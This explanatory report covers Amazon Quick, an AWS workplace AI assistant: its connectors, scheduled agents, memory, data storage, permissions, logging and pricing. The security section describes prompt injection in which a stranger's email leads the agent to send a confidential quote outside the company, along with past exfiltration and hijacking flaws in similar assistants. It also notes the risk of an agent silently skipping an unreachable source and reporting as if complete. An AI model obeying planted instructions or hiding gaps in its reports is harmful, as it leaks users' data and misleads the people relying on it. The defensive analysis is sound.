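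An MCP server that a user adds in the desktop app counts as a local connector, even if the server is on the internet and is added by web address. Its tools work only when that user's computer is on and connected. To make the same server available overnight and on the phone, its owner has to set it up as a cloud connector, which runs from the company's Quick account.

When Quick runs web tools in AWS's data centres, a company's own web filters do not check the pages it visits, although an administrator can turn off web search and the remote browser. Quick may also return a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again. This matters little for a page that rarely changes, such as a company's history, but an agent that checks a competitor's prices every morning could report yesterday's prices.

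### A scheduled task that needs both

The representative might want a report at 6 a.m. each weekday on customers whose deliveries might be late. The agent would have to read overnight emails in Outlook, look up open orders in Salesforce and search the web for news of port strikes. It would also have to check stock levels in a warehouse database, which it reaches through an MCP server on her laptop.

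If she leaves the laptop awake with the app running, the agent can use all four sources and post the report to her feed. If the laptop is closed, the agent can still use Outlook, Salesforce and web search, but not the warehouse database. AWS advised in October that the computer must be on when a run needs a local tool. It did not specify whether the agent skips that step, waits, or abandons the run if the computer is off.

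The agent could do the most harm by skipping the step without mentioning it. The report might then list a customer's order as on track because no port is on strike, even though the warehouse has run out of the product. To prevent this, the representative could instruct the agent to list any sources it could not reach at the top of the report.

She could also have her IT department set up the warehouse server as a cloud connector, so that the job no longer depends on her laptop, or move the whole report to 8:30, when she is usually at her desk. If the stock figures were in a spreadsheet, she could upload it to a space, but the agent would miss any later changes to the copy on her laptop. Updating a Salesforce record as part of the job would add another obstacle, because by default Quick requests approval before changing anything in another application.

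On August 17, AWS's *Troubleshooting* warned that scheduled tasks ran on the computer, and that if the computer was off or the app was closed, a task did not run until its next scheduled time. The same report, if missed at 6 a.m. on Friday, would therefore have been due again on Monday, even if every source it needed was online.

### What the knowledge graph records

An agent that works at night gets much of its background on the user's job from the knowledge graph, which Quick builds by extracting entities, such as people and projects, from the user's data. Suppose Priya, who works at the hospital, emails that she needs the revised quote for the scanner project before Thursday's call. Quick might extract a person, a customer, a project, an event and a task from this message, then link Priya to the other four.

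In June, AWS's *Knowledge graph* listed ten categories of entity, including products, places and company jargon. The current set is wider and also includes decisions and dashboards. To answer AWS's example question, "What's the latest on Project Meridian?", Quick finds the project in the graph and follows its links to the people involved, recent meetings, documents and chat channels. Quick can therefore find a relevant message that never mentions the project by name, which an ordinary keyword search would miss.

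The graph draws on connected applications, such as email and Slack, once the user turns on a setting called auto-ingest. It can also draw on local folders. The 14 November version of AWS's *Knowledge graph* describes a separate setting for each folder, so a user can include a folder of proposals and leave out one with salary records.

In June, users could switch extraction from connected applications on or off separately for Slack, email and everything else. By 25 November, AWS's *Your knowledge graph and My context* described a single switch for all of them, so users can no longer choose on the settings page to let Quick learn from Slack but not from email.

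Users can inspect the graph by opening My context from the account menu and choosing the Knowledge graph tab. Quick draws each entity as a dot and each relationship as a line, with larger dots for entities that have more connections. The display shows between 50 and 1,000 entities at a time. AWS's June example had 3,147 entities, so even the largest display would have left out about two thirds of them. Searching by name is therefore a better way to find what Quick has recorded about one person.

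Selecting an entity shows a short AI-written summary, the related entities, and the files and messages from which Quick extracted it. These sources are the most useful for finding mistakes. For example, if Quick has merged two customers named Priya from different companies, the sources will include emails from both companies. The user can correct an entity's name or category, or delete it along with all its links.

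A user can also erase the whole graph by choosing Reset and typing "reset". Neither kind of deletion can be undone. Neither deletes the original emails and files, so Quick can rebuild the graph from them if auto-ingest is still on. To keep the graph empty, a user also has to turn off auto-ingest and any folder extraction.

### What memory records

Memory holds the facts and preferences that Quick learns from conversations, whereas the graph comes mostly from the user's applications and files. AWS introduced memory for chat agents in December 2025, before the desktop app existed. According to AWS's *Amazon Quick Suite now supports memory for chat agents* (2025), people had been repeating their preferred answer format and explaining the same acronyms in every conversation. With memory, a representative who tells Quick once to quote prices without tax should not have to repeat the instruction.

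Besides preferences, the desktop preview remembered procedures and which tools had worked for a task, each with a score for how confident Quick was. Quick can also use messages the user has written to build a profile of their writing style, which AWS calls an engram. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* lists a control that lets administrators block engrams.

Users can view, edit and delete individual memories in My context. They can also stop Quick from learning from conversations, searching past conversations or extracting entities from connected services, according to AWS's *Settings*. For a sensitive question, incognito mode keeps Quick from learning from the chat, although a company's logs can still include the chat.

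Quick stores the graph, the memories and the saved conversations separately, so deleting something from one leaves it in the others. Suppose the representative moves to a new team and wants to delete what Quick has stored about the hospital. Resetting the graph would remove Priya and the scanner project, but a memory that the hospital likes short emails might remain. She would need to delete that memory too, and perhaps her old chats about the account.

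In August, AWS did not support chat memory in accounts that used customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls instead of AWS. The firms most cautious about their data therefore had to choose between controlling their keys and using chat memory.

### From the laptop to the account

On 30 May, AWS's *Security, privacy, and architecture* described the desktop app as "local-first". By 23 November, AWS's guide described nearly the opposite arrangement:

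| | Guide of 30 May | Guide of 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | User's computer | AWS |
| Conversations | User's computer | Quick account |
| Memory and knowledge graph | User's computer | Quick account |
| Index of local folders | User's computer | Quick account |
| Tokens for connected services | User's computer | Quick account |

The overnight report could not run without the tokens. When they were stored only on the laptop, an agent in a data centre could not open Outlook by itself. AWS now keeps the tokens for cloud connectors in a "token vault" in the customer's account.

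According to AWS's guide of 17 August, the agents' scheduled tasks still ran on the computer. On 9 September, AWS announced that they now ran in the cloud. It is less clear when data storage moved from the computer to the account. The latest evidence for local storage is a blog post of 31 August by two engineers who found their conversations and knowledge graph in files on disk. The earliest clear statement that the data belongs in the account is in AWS's desktop overview of 14 November, so storage probably moved between those two dates.

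Amazon most likely moved Quick's memory from the computer to the cloud with the September release. It began syncing chats and folders between phones and computers that day, and agents that run in the cloud are of limited use if their memory is on a laptop that is asleep. AWS's warnings about deleting Quick's folder on the computer are also consistent with this timing. In August, AWS warned that deleting the folder would remove conversations, memory and the knowledge graph, but its October troubleshooting page warned only about "all local data".

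However, syncing alone does not prove that the main copy had moved. AWS announced in April that the web and desktop versions shared memory, the knowledge graph and agents, when the guide described all three as stored on the user's machine. The June guide to the knowledge graph helps explain how both could be true. It described the graph as stored on the computer and also "backed up to your AWS account" so that it would be available on other devices. At least one copy of the graph was therefore in the cloud three months before the general release.

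AWS also dropped its privacy promise while there were still signs that the app stored data locally. In May, it had told users that their conversations, files and personal context "stay on your computer". By 13 July, AWS's *Security, privacy, and architecture* no longer contained that sentence. It listed only settings, temporary data and sign-in tokens for other services as data the app needed to keep on the computer, and did not specify where conversations were stored.

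Amazon's sales material was more emphatic. Amazon Business, the company's shop for business customers, offers a discount on the Plus plan. In June, its page *Amazon Quick, your AI assistant for work* said that conversation history, memory and file indexes on the desktop were "stored locally and never uploaded to the cloud". The page did not mention the knowledge graph, so the backup did not strictly contradict it. But all three are now in the Quick account, and anyone who chose Quick because of that assurance should check the current guide and reconsider.

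### What users gained and gave up

Moving the data let people continue a desktop conversation on a phone and gave overnight agents the same memory as daytime ones. It should also make a lost or broken laptop easier to replace, because a user who signs in on a new computer should find their conversations and knowledge graph there. They would mainly have to set up folder access and local MCP servers again.

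The drawback is that AWS now holds a detailed record of a person's working life. The knowledge graph is more revealing than any single email because it brings together who someone works with, what they work on and what they have promised to do. It also covers colleagues and customers who never signed up for Quick. When this record was only on a laptop, an intruder had to get into that laptop to read it, but in a Quick account its safety depends on AWS's security, the company's administrators and every device from which the user signs in.

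AWS encrypts the stored data, keeps each user's data separate and does not use it to train AI models. The Settings page has a selector for the region where AWS stores and processes an account's data, but according to the November guide, the model and web search can run in other regions. A company legally required to keep data in one country would need to check AWS's list of those regions as well as its own setting.

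AWS deletes conversations and their attachments after 30 days without activity, according to its guide to removing users, so a chat is a poor place to keep the only copy of an important analysis. The period has changed before. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Quick User Guide* records an increase from 30 to 90 days in March 2026. The desktop period may also differ, because the desktop guide refers to a separate page for its own limits.

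Colleagues can't see an employee's conversations, and administrators can't open them in Quick even after the employee leaves. Deleting the employee's account doesn't immediately delete the history, because the 30-day period still applies.

The preview was less private than "local-first" suggested, though. AWS acknowledged in May that the app called AI models over the network, so each question left the computer, along with whatever Quick had gathered to answer it. The emails and Slack messages used to build the knowledge graph were already on other companies' servers. The preview's advantage was that it kept the accumulated record on the laptop, apart from the backup of the graph.

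Some of the risks of local storage remain. The app still keeps logs, browser data and previews of opened files in an unencrypted folder on the computer, which any program running under the same login can read. Uninstalling Quick leaves some data behind, so it is not a reliable way to clear a work laptop before returning it. AWS advises companies to turn on full-disk encryption, which protects the files if someone steals the computer while it is switched off.

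Giving Quick access to a local folder does not upload its files, but users can also choose to index the folder, which puts its content in the Quick account. A user with a folder of confidential contracts could allow access and leave indexing off, so that Quick would read a contract only when a task required it. The relevant text would still go to the model, and any passages quoted in the answer would be saved with the conversation.

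### The history that vanished after an upgrade

Dima Kramskoy, a solutions architect at the cloud consultancy DoiT, moved from a personal Quick plan to Enterprise and opened the app to find no conversations, agents, knowledge graph or learned preferences. Kramskoy and Gao (2026), in *You Switched to Amazon Quick Enterprise — And Lost Everything. Here's the Fix*, found the data on disk and traced its apparent disappearance to the way the app organised its files.

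Quick kept a separate folder on the computer for each identity a person signed in with. Kramskoy's months of history were in the folder for the personal login, and the folder for the new company login was empty. Quick had not deleted anything, but it did not check the old folder or offer to move its contents.

They solved this by closing Quick, copying everything from the old folder into the new one, restarting the computer and signing in again. The conversations, agents, knowledge graph and memories reappeared, but Kramskoy had to authorise the connections to Slack, Outlook and Google again because their tokens belonged to the old identity. The Quick team at AWS told the pair that their approach was sound and that it had no official method.

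This fix probably no longer works, because it depended on the folder containing the user's history, which AWS now keeps in the Quick account. Copying the folder today would mostly transfer settings and temporary files. Someone who upgraded before the move and never copied the old folder may still want to check whether the files are there and back them up before trying anything.

The underlying problem may well remain. A personal plan and an employer's Enterprise plan are different accounts, and AWS's November guide describes no way to transfer conversations or memories between them. Keeping them separate makes sense, because an employee may not want months of personal chats in an account that the employer manages. But an upgrade can still leave a user with an assistant that has none of their earlier conversations or memories.

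Waiting could also do more harm than it did in August, because conversations in an unused account may expire after 30 days, whereas Kramskoy's old files would have stayed on the disk until someone deleted them. Anyone switching plans should first download the documents they need and copy important conversations, custom instructions and skills. They should also keep the old account open until they confirm that the new one has what they need.

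## What can go wrong when Quick reads messages and acts on them?

An assistant that reads email can mistake part of an email for instructions. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that place such text in a message, document or web page. These attacks can work because a language model receives the user's request and the material it has looked up as one long run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from content. Developers train models to ignore instructions from outside sources, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but no known method stops all of them.

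An attacker can get a message to Quick without a password. Anyone who knows a sales representative's address can email her, and Quick's feed agent will read the email at its next check, possibly before she does.

The same confusion can happen without an attacker. A colleague may forward a long thread in which someone wrote "please cancel Thursday's demo" about a demo that took place last month. If Quick treats this as a current request, it could propose cancelling the wrong meeting.

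### Two conditions for harm

In the August 2026 version of its security guide, AWS tells administrators to check whether the assistant can read content from outside the company's trust boundary (the set of sources the company controls and considers safe) and whether it can take consequential actions. An attack that makes the assistant act needs both abilities at once, so narrowing either one reduces the risk.

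A stranger could email the representative to ask for a brochure and include a passage, written for AI assistants, that requests the hospital's latest quote. Her Outlook connector can meet both conditions by itself, because it fetches email from strangers and can send email. If she has let Quick send messages without her approval, the agent could email the hospital's confidential quote to a competitor.

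Removing the first condition means keeping the stranger's message away from the agent. For example, the representative could prepare quotes with an agent that works only from the company's price list and has no access to email or the web. This doesn't work for an agent that sorts her inbox, because it has to read strangers' emails to do so.

For the inbox, removing the action is more practical. If the connector's owner turns off the sending tool, Quick can still read and summarise the brochure request, but it can't email anyone. The representative then writes her replies in Outlook, which takes longer. An approval step is a compromise in which Quick drafts the message and she approves it before it is sent. If she reads the draft first, she may notice that the reply to a brochure request contains the hospital's prices, but if she approves it unread, the step doesn't protect her.

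She could also split the work between two routines, since a routine can use only the tools listed in its settings. One would read outside email but have no tools for sending anything, and the other would send updates based on internal records. Something from the stranger's email might still reach the second routine through memory. AWS warns that past conversations and the entities Quick extracts from connected services can influence later sessions. Turning off the second routine's memory setting would reduce this risk.

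A web search is easy to overlook as an action, but AWS counts it as one because the query goes to an outside company. According to AWS's *Outbound connections and data egress in Amazon Quick*, the assistant derives its search queries from the user's request. Unlike a search for "port strikes", a search for a named customer's planned takeover could reveal a secret, even though Quick has changed nothing.

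AWS's model also leaves out actions by people. If an email gives false new bank details for a supplier, Quick may repeat them in a summary, and the representative may pass them on to the finance department. Disabling Quick's sending tool would not prevent that. She would need to open the original message and check the details with the supplier by phone.

Quick's built-in screening checks users' requests for harmful content and prompt attacks, but AWS does not describe a similar check on content that Quick retrieves, such as a malicious email. Administrators can also block up to 50 words or phrases, but the blocklist works only in chat agents and flows on the web, not in the desktop app. It also catches only exact matches, so an attacker could avoid it by using a synonym.

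### Flaws in comparable assistants

Amazon Q Business, Quick's predecessor, had a prompt injection flaw. Willison (2024), in *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*, described how planted instructions could have made the chatbot leak a user's earlier conversation through a link. Amazon fixed it by preventing the chatbot from producing any links, including useful ones. In terms of AWS's later model, this fix removed the action, which was more dependable than trying to recognise every malicious document.

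AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers prompt injection in two of its coding assistants. If a user had a chat open and directed the assistant to a malicious file, some commands could run without the user's confirmation, so an approval step protects users only from the actions that trigger it.

In August 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported similar trouble with Rovo, the assistant made by the workplace software company Atlassian. Because of a flaw, a single malicious link could cause Rovo to send company data to an outsider. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

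Researchers at the security firm Zenity found a different kind of flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the service that hosts Quick's own agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Un seul prompt a suffi à détourner tous les agents IA* (2026), an attacker who could message one publicly accessible agent could take control of every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region. AWS fixed the flaw and tightened agents' default permissions. The article does not report that the flaw affected Quick.

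### Who decides what Quick may do

Before Quick uses a tool, it checks settings made by up to three people. The administrator comes first and can block a whole capability, such as web search. The connector's owner, usually someone in IT who has shared it with colleagues, then decides how each of its tools may work. The user chooses last. Each person can only narrow what the previous one allowed, according to the November version of AWS's desktop security guide.

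If the administrator permits the Outlook connector and the connector's owner sets the sending tool to Always ask, the representative must approve each email and can't turn that requirement off. If the owner disables the tool, she can't send email through that connector. AWS gave connector owners this control over individual tools in September (*Amazon Quick adds new tool settings and Model Context Protocol (MCP) sync*, 2026).

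The default settings depend on whether a tool reads or writes, as the November guide to connectors from AWS sets out:

| Who chooses | Options | Default for reading | Default for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector owner | Let users choose, Always ask, Disabled | Let users choose | Let users choose |
| User | Always allow, Ask each time, Always deny | Always allow | Ask each time |

With these defaults, Quick can search the representative's mailbox freely but needs her approval to send an email. She can change either setting. If she selects Always allow for sending, the stranger's email in the earlier example could cause Quick to send an email without her approval.

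After Quick applies its rules, the other application applies its own. When Quick uses the representative's identity in Salesforce, it can't open records that are closed to her. Some connectors use a shared credential instead, which may open records she couldn't see herself. Whoever sets up such a connector should give the credential only the access the job needs.

Tools from MCP servers need a separate rule because Quick has no built-in information about what each one does. Quick treats an MCP tool as a reading tool if the server marks it as read-only, and as a writing tool otherwise. A missing mark therefore causes only an extra approval request, but a false one is more dangerous because a tool that deletes records would run without approval if its maker had labelled it read-only. AWS leaves it to customers to assess whether outside MCP servers are trustworthy.

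Even a tool correctly marked read-only can send information outside the company. To look up a customer in an outside database, Quick has to send the customer's name to the server, and may send more. A company that handles confidential deals might reasonably set some reading tools to Always ask.

Servers also change over time. When Quick finds new tools on a server the company already uses, it leaves them disabled until the connector's owner reviews them. The same updates can change the descriptions of tools the owner has already approved, and AWS does not mention a new review for those. It therefore makes sense for owners of sensitive connectors to recheck the descriptions periodically.

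On the laptop, Quick can delegate programming work to coding agents, and how closely the user can supervise them depends partly on the agent. With Kiro, Amazon's agent, the user can set each tool to off, ask or automatic. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, does not support the permission system that Quick uses for this, so it runs with full access. AWS tells users to add only coding agents that their organisation has approved.

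### A block that worked only on the screen

Administrators' controls have failed at least once. Early in 2026, Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, discovered that users could still reach Quick's chat agents after an administrator had switched them off. Quick enforced the block in its interface but not on its servers, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026). Kao's firm blocked chat agents for an entire test account, signed in as an ordinary user and sent a request, which a chat agent answered.

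Fog Security reported the flaw to AWS on 4 March, and AWS finished installing a fix in all regions by 12 March. The flaw did not let anyone into another company's account. AWS rated its severity as "none", issued no public advisory and did not tell customers. In May it said that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to do anything.

Kao objected that administrators had relied on a control that did not work, and compared it to calling a door locked when it was only closed. His objection is strongest for companies that had to prevent AI use for legal or contractual reasons. They may have told an auditor that nobody could use the chat agents, which was untrue even if no data leaked. Custom permissions, the settings that failed, were also the only way to block individual Quick features. Help Net Security advises administrators who used these settings before mid-March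 to ask AWS how the flaw affects their audits.

### When an agent needs approval and nobody is there

According to the November guide to Mission Control from AWS, a scheduled agent that reaches an action requiring approval stops until the user approves or denies it. If the representative's 6 a.m. report includes an update to a Salesforce record, Quick can do the reading while she sleeps, but the update has to wait until she approves it. The request appears in Mission Control among the agents that need input.

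Waiting for approval is safer than guessing, but what the agent read can go out of date in the meantime. AWS gives no time limit for the approval. If she approves the update at 11 a.m., the agent may be acting on what it read five hours earlier, and a colleague could have corrected the record since then. She should check the current record before approving the update.

According to AWS's November guide, if a run needs a file or program on a computer that is switched off, Quick skips the run and marks it as skipped in Mission Control. AWS had left this point open in October. If the representative's laptop were off, they would get no report that morning, which is at least easier to notice than a report with one source missing.

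Some customers want fewer approval requests. By June, a customer had complained on AWS's support forum, in a question titled *How to disable per action allow deny prompts for connector write actions*, that Quick requested permission for every email draft and SharePoint upload. Reading worked smoothly, but the requests broke the company's unattended agents. According to AWS's November guide, a user can now avoid these requests by choosing "Always allow", if the connector's owner permits it.

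That choice is reasonable for some actions but reckless for others. An agent that saves a draft in the representative's mailbox can do little damage, because she still has to send it. An agent that emails customers can embarrass the company while she is asleep. She would be safer letting the agent save drafts without approval but requiring her approval before it sends anything. With fewer requests, she may also read each one more carefully, since someone who approves 40 routine actions a day soon stops reading them.

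Quick Automate, the older tool for long processes, has different safeguards. Its scheduled workflows sign in with a service credential instead of the user's own account, so they can reach whatever that credential allows, even if the person who built the workflow isn't entitled to see it. They also run without human approval unless the builder adds a review step, which pauses the workflow until someone responds.

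### Does every decision stay with the user?

AWS says in its August security guide, under the heading "No universal human review requirement", that actions a user requests in the web version run immediately and that automated workflows run without anyone's involvement. The slogan in its September launch post, "every decision stays yours", promises more control than the guide describes.

The November guide is closer to the slogan. Tools that write now default to "Ask each time", and a scheduled run waits for an answer. This may be partly a change in the product and partly a correction to the guide, because the customer on the support forum was complaining about approval requests before August. But AWS still does not require approval for every action. Users can switch it off for their own tools, people who build automations in Quick Automate can leave it out, and tools that only read don't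 need it.

The slogan is roughly accurate for emails, calendar changes and updates to business records under a new user's default settings, but it isn't true for every account. To find out whether people approve Quick's actions, a manager has to check how the company has configured each connector and workflow.

### Are conversations private?

AWS also promised in the launch post that "your conversations stay private". Colleagues can't open them, but the employer can arrange to receive copies.

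An administrator can have Quick send chat logs to storage the company controls. According to AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Quick using CloudWatch Logs*, each record identifies the user and contains the user's message and Quick's reply. It also lists the names of attached files and the sources Quick cited. The company can mask personal information in the logs, but it has to set this up.

AWS's November desktop guide confirms that the logs also include incognito chats, which employees might assume nobody else can read. If the representative uses an incognito chat to ask how to report her manager for bullying, her employer may receive the question with her identity attached.

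Chat logging is off until an administrator sets it up, and it does not capture earlier conversations. It requires a Professional or Enterprise subscription, so it isn't available for personal Free or Plus accounts. AWS does not describe any notice in the app that tells employees when logging is on, so they would have to ask. It is safest to assume that the employer can read a company account.

Employers can have good reasons to keep these logs, such as investigating a leak or answering a regulator. AWS advertised that ability in the same launch post, telling customers both that conversations remain private and that "everything is auditable". Both claims can be true only if conversations are private from everyone except the employer.

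### Can a company keep track of what Quick does?

When Amazon launched the desktop preview in April, VentureBeat's *AWS Quick's personal knowledge graph is making orchestration decisions* warned that companies could find Quick hard to oversee. Many companies manage their AI agents through a central system that determines which information an agent receives and which steps it follows. Quick instead bases its suggestions on what it has learned about each user, so two people with the same job could receive different suggestions at different times, and the central system would not show why. VentureBeat called this risk "shadow orchestration", although it acknowledged that Quick's actions remain subject to the company's permissions.

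Upal Saha, co-founder and chief technology officer of the software company Bem, criticized platforms for autonomous agents more broadly, including AgentCore. Saha told VentureBeat that once an agent reasons through several steps, nobody can fully explain the result. Saha considers that acceptable for a demonstration but not for insurance claims, where a regulator may demand a record of every automated decision from the past three years.

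An AWS spokesperson replied that Quick gives individuals flexibility while the IT department controls "what's connected and what data flows where". This is a fair answer to the worry that Quick might reach systems it shouldn't, but it doesn't address Saha's complaint about explaining decisions that an agent makes with information it is allowed to use.

AWS has since given administrators more control. In August, it introduced a setting that denies users new AI features until an administrator allows them (AWS, *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions*, 2026). Before that, everyone got new features on the day of release. The September release added per-user permissions, so a company can block a feature for most staff and allow it for a small group of testers. These permissions require an Enterprise subscription. The IT department can also use device management to apply company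 policies to the desktop app and control when it updates.

Quick now connects to Microsoft Purview, which companies use to attach sensitivity labels to documents. Depending on the label, Quick can block a file, allow it or warn the user. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports data loss prevention with Microsoft Purview* (2026), a bank or similar firm stops staff from uploading "Highly Confidential" files to shared spaces but lets them upload "Internal" files after a warning. The administrator also chooses a default for labels without their own rule, including, according to AWS's *Data loss prevention*, labels the company creates later. The protection depends on accurate labels and would not, by itself, stop someone from typing a confidential figure into a chat.

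These additions strengthen the spokesperson's answer by giving companies more control over features, devices and files, but they do little to explain why Quick made a particular suggestion. Administrators can forbid employees from adding local connectors and coding agents, but administrators who allow them can't see which ones each employee has added.

A company could meet part of Saha's demand with Quick's logs. If the administrator has turned on detailed enough logging, AWS CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, can show that a connector sent an email. The chat logs can show what the user asked and what Quick replied. The company decides how long to keep its copies of the logs, so it can build a three-year record if it starts collecting them early enough.

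Neither log would fully explain the leak in the brochure example. Chat logs leave out the text of documents that Quick retrieves, so they would not contain the stranger's instructions. Investigators would have to find the original email in the mailbox. The logs also don't prevent leaks, and AWS sends no immediate alert unless the company has set one up.

AWS also points to compliance with HIPAA, FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These matter to buyers, but none of them shows how often an agent will resist a malicious email. FedRAMP is the US government's process for approving cloud services, a SOC 2 report contains an auditor's findings about a supplier's controls, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. HIPAA is a US health privacy law, and the government issues no certificate for it. A hospital can use a service that supports HIPAA compliance and still break the law by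 giving the wrong staff access to patient records.

In early December, AWS previewed AWS Greenlight, a service that addresses the problem more directly. Customers write rules for their agents in plain language, and Greenlight turns them into fixed, enforceable rules. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that it also looks for combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. One such combination is permission to read emails from strangers and to send email without approval. Millward does not mention whether Greenlight will work with Quick.

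## What does Quick cost?

Quick costs $0 to $125 per user per month. AWS offers the Free, Plus and Max plans to individuals and teams. Organisations that want single sign-on and central controls buy the Essentials, Professional or Enterprise plan through an AWS account, and AWS charges each account a flat $250 a month on top of its users' subscriptions.

The prices and allowances below come from AWS's current pricing page:

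| Plan | Price per user per month | Agent hours per user per month | Index storage per user | Maximum users | Monthly account fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Not published | 1 GB | 1 | None |
| Plus | $20 billed annually, $25 billed monthly | Not published | 10 GB | 300 | None |
| Max | $100 billed annually, $125 billed monthly | Not published | 50 GB | 300 | None |
| Essentials | $3 | 1 (3 until 31 January 2027) | 1 GB | No limit | $250 |
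| Professional | $20 | 8 | 25 GB | No limit | $250 |
| Enterprise | $40 | 18 | 50 GB | No limit | $250 |

Agent hours measure the time Quick spends working. Index storage is the total size of the original files that Quick has indexed for search, so a 200 MB presentation counts as 200 MB even if most of it is pictures. AWS pools storage across an organisation but lists agent hours per user.

All six plans now include chat, research, the desktop app and the tool for building applications. Only Enterprise lets users create dashboards and use Quick Automate. Essentials and Professional have almost the same features and differ mainly in hours and storage.

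Members of Amazon's Prime Business programme can get 20% off Plus unless they already pay for Quick, according to Amazon Business's Canadian site.

### What changed between April and November

AWS already sold Professional and Enterprise when it launched Free and Plus in April. AWSInsider's *Getting Started with Amazon Quick, a Cloud Agentic AI Solution* listed their prices as $20 and $40, plus the $250 fee, and none of these figures has changed. The article described the fee as unusual for AWS, which generally charges by consumption. That lets small customers keep their bills low, and the writer's own AWS bill for the previous month was four cents.

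On 3 September, AWS's *Introducing Amazon Quick Max* (2026) announced a plan with five times the usage and storage of Plus. Max also costs five times as much, so there is no bulk discount. A customer who uses half the Max allowance pays twice as much per unit of work as a Plus customer who uses their full allowance.

Six days later, AWS raised the monthly allowance from 4 to 8 agent hours on Professional and from 8 to 18 on Enterprise. Excluding the account fee, the price of an included hour fell from $5 on both plans to $2.50 on Professional and about $2.22 on Enterprise.

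Essentials followed in November. It adds Quick's AI features to the old Reader subscription, which let employees view QuickSight dashboards. AWS began adding these features on 30 October at no extra charge per user, according to its community post reprinted by Releasebot. In September, GeekWire had reported that the cheapest business plan cost $20.

AWS turned the new features on by default, so a company with 2,000 dashboard readers could find that all of them had an AI assistant. Administrators who don't want this can apply a permission profile that restores the old view.

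### What uses agent hours

AWS counts the seconds Quick spends working on a request, whether a user types it on a laptop or phone or a schedule starts it. Chats, research reports, automated workflows, generated documents and custom applications all count. Reading an answer or reopening an old chat doesn't add to the total.

An ordinary chat therefore usually uses less agent time than the conversation takes. If a sales representative spends ten minutes asking questions and Quick works for three of them, the chat uses closer to three agent minutes than ten. Larger jobs can use more agent time than they take to finish, because Quick may run several steps at once. If it searches her email, Salesforce and the web in parallel for five minutes each, the job could finish in five minutes but use 15 agent minutes.

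AWS usually charges for the time Quick spends waiting for other software, too. For example, when Quick updates a Salesforce record, it keeps the connection open until Salesforce confirms the change. The same question can therefore cost more when a company's database is slow.

*Limit profiles*, an AWS guide for administrators, describes how Quick Flows is metered differently, as excluding "idle and waiting time". The two descriptions would be consistent if that phrase covers only pauses when Quick has nothing to do, such as waiting for a person, but AWS doesn't explain the distinction. A company that relies on flows connected to slow systems should measure a few of them before estimating its bill.

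The mode also affects the rate at which a job uses agent hours. Fast has the lowest rate, Balanced is in the middle, and Smart has the highest. AWS doesn't publish the rates, so an agent hour may not equal 60 minutes of work. If Smart counted double, for example, a four-minute job would use eight agent minutes. Someone who runs a simple daily summary in Smart mode could probably save agent hours by switching it to Fast.

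Free, Plus and Max customers can't do this rough arithmetic, because AWS doesn't say how many hours they get. AWS's *Understanding usage on the Amazon Quick Plus and Max plans* describes a monthly limit and a shorter session limit, which is a percentage of the monthly one. A customer who uses Quick heavily all afternoon may have to pause even with most of the month's allowance left. Unused allowance expires at the end of the billing month. AWS recommends starting a new chat for each topic, because Quick reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn.

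### Going over the allowance

An extra agent hour costs $3. Extra storage costs $5 per GB per month once the organisation has filled its shared pool. An undated copy of AWS's user guide gives $15 per GB, which is probably an older price.

On Essentials and Professional, users can't exceed their hours until an administrator creates a limit profile, a setting that caps how much each person can use. Enterprise users can exceed theirs without one. The administrators' guide seems to contradict this, since it lists the plan's allowance as the default cap for everyone. Setting a limit for Enterprise users at the start would make the bill more predictable, because one person's agents could otherwise use 100 extra hours and add $300 to it.

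AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits* (2026) introduced these profiles in August. An administrator can apply one to a person, a role or the whole account, and the most specific one applies. If the account's limit is 8 hours and the representative's own limit is 12, she can use up to 12. The limit counts both included and paid hours, so on Professional she would have 8 included hours and up to 4 paid ones.

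When a user reaches the limit, Quick blocks new agent work until the next billing cycle but keeps existing files. The block presumably also applies to scheduled agents. In that case, if the representative used up her hours chatting by the 20th, her morning reports would stop for the rest of the month.

Extra usage is off by default for Plus and Max customers, who can turn it on themselves but have to set a spending cap. If they upgrade during the month, AWS recalculates that month's usage against the larger allowance, which can reduce or cancel the extra charges. Free customers who use up their allowance have to upgrade or wait.

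### Five users and a hundred users

The $250 fee matters a great deal to a small team and very little to a large one. These are the monthly totals before any extra usage:

| Plan | 5 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Plus, billed annually | $100 | $2,000 |
| Essentials | $265 | $550 |
| Professional | $350 | $2,250 |
| Enterprise | $450 | $4,250 |

A five-person firm on Professional pays $70 per person each month, including $50 toward the $250 fee. With 100 people, the fee adds $2.50 per person, for a total of $22.50 each. A five-person firm that doesn't need the business controls would save $250 a month by choosing Plus.

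Essentials becomes cheaper than Plus at 15 users, when Essentials costs $295 and Plus costs $300. But the standard allowance on Essentials is one agent hour and 1 GB of storage, so it suits people who use Quick occasionally.

A company can also mix business plans in one account and pay the fee once. With 90 people on Essentials and 10 on Professional, the bill would be $720, less than a third of the cost of putting everyone on Professional.

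### A morning briefing on Essentials

If an Essentials user schedules a briefing for every working day and each one uses four agent minutes, a month with 22 working days requires 88 minutes. The standard allowance of one hour covers 15 briefings, so Quick would stop producing them on the sixteenth working day, even if the user had asked it for nothing else that month.

If the administrator raised the limit to two hours, the extra 28 minutes would cost only $1.40. The administrator would have to do this before the briefing stops.

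Short jobs that run often can use just as much. A routine that checks the inbox every 30 minutes would run 16 times in an eight-hour day. If each check took ten seconds, the routine would use about 59 minutes over the same 22 days.

### When Professional is cheaper than Essentials

Let h be the number of agent hours one person uses in a month. The account fee is the same on both plans, so it drops out of the comparison. With the standard allowance, and assuming the administrator permits extra hours, the monthly costs in dollars are:

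- Essentials, for one hour or more: 3 + 3(h − 1) = 3h
- Professional, up to eight hours: 20
- Professional, above eight hours: 20 + 3(h − 8) = 3h − 4

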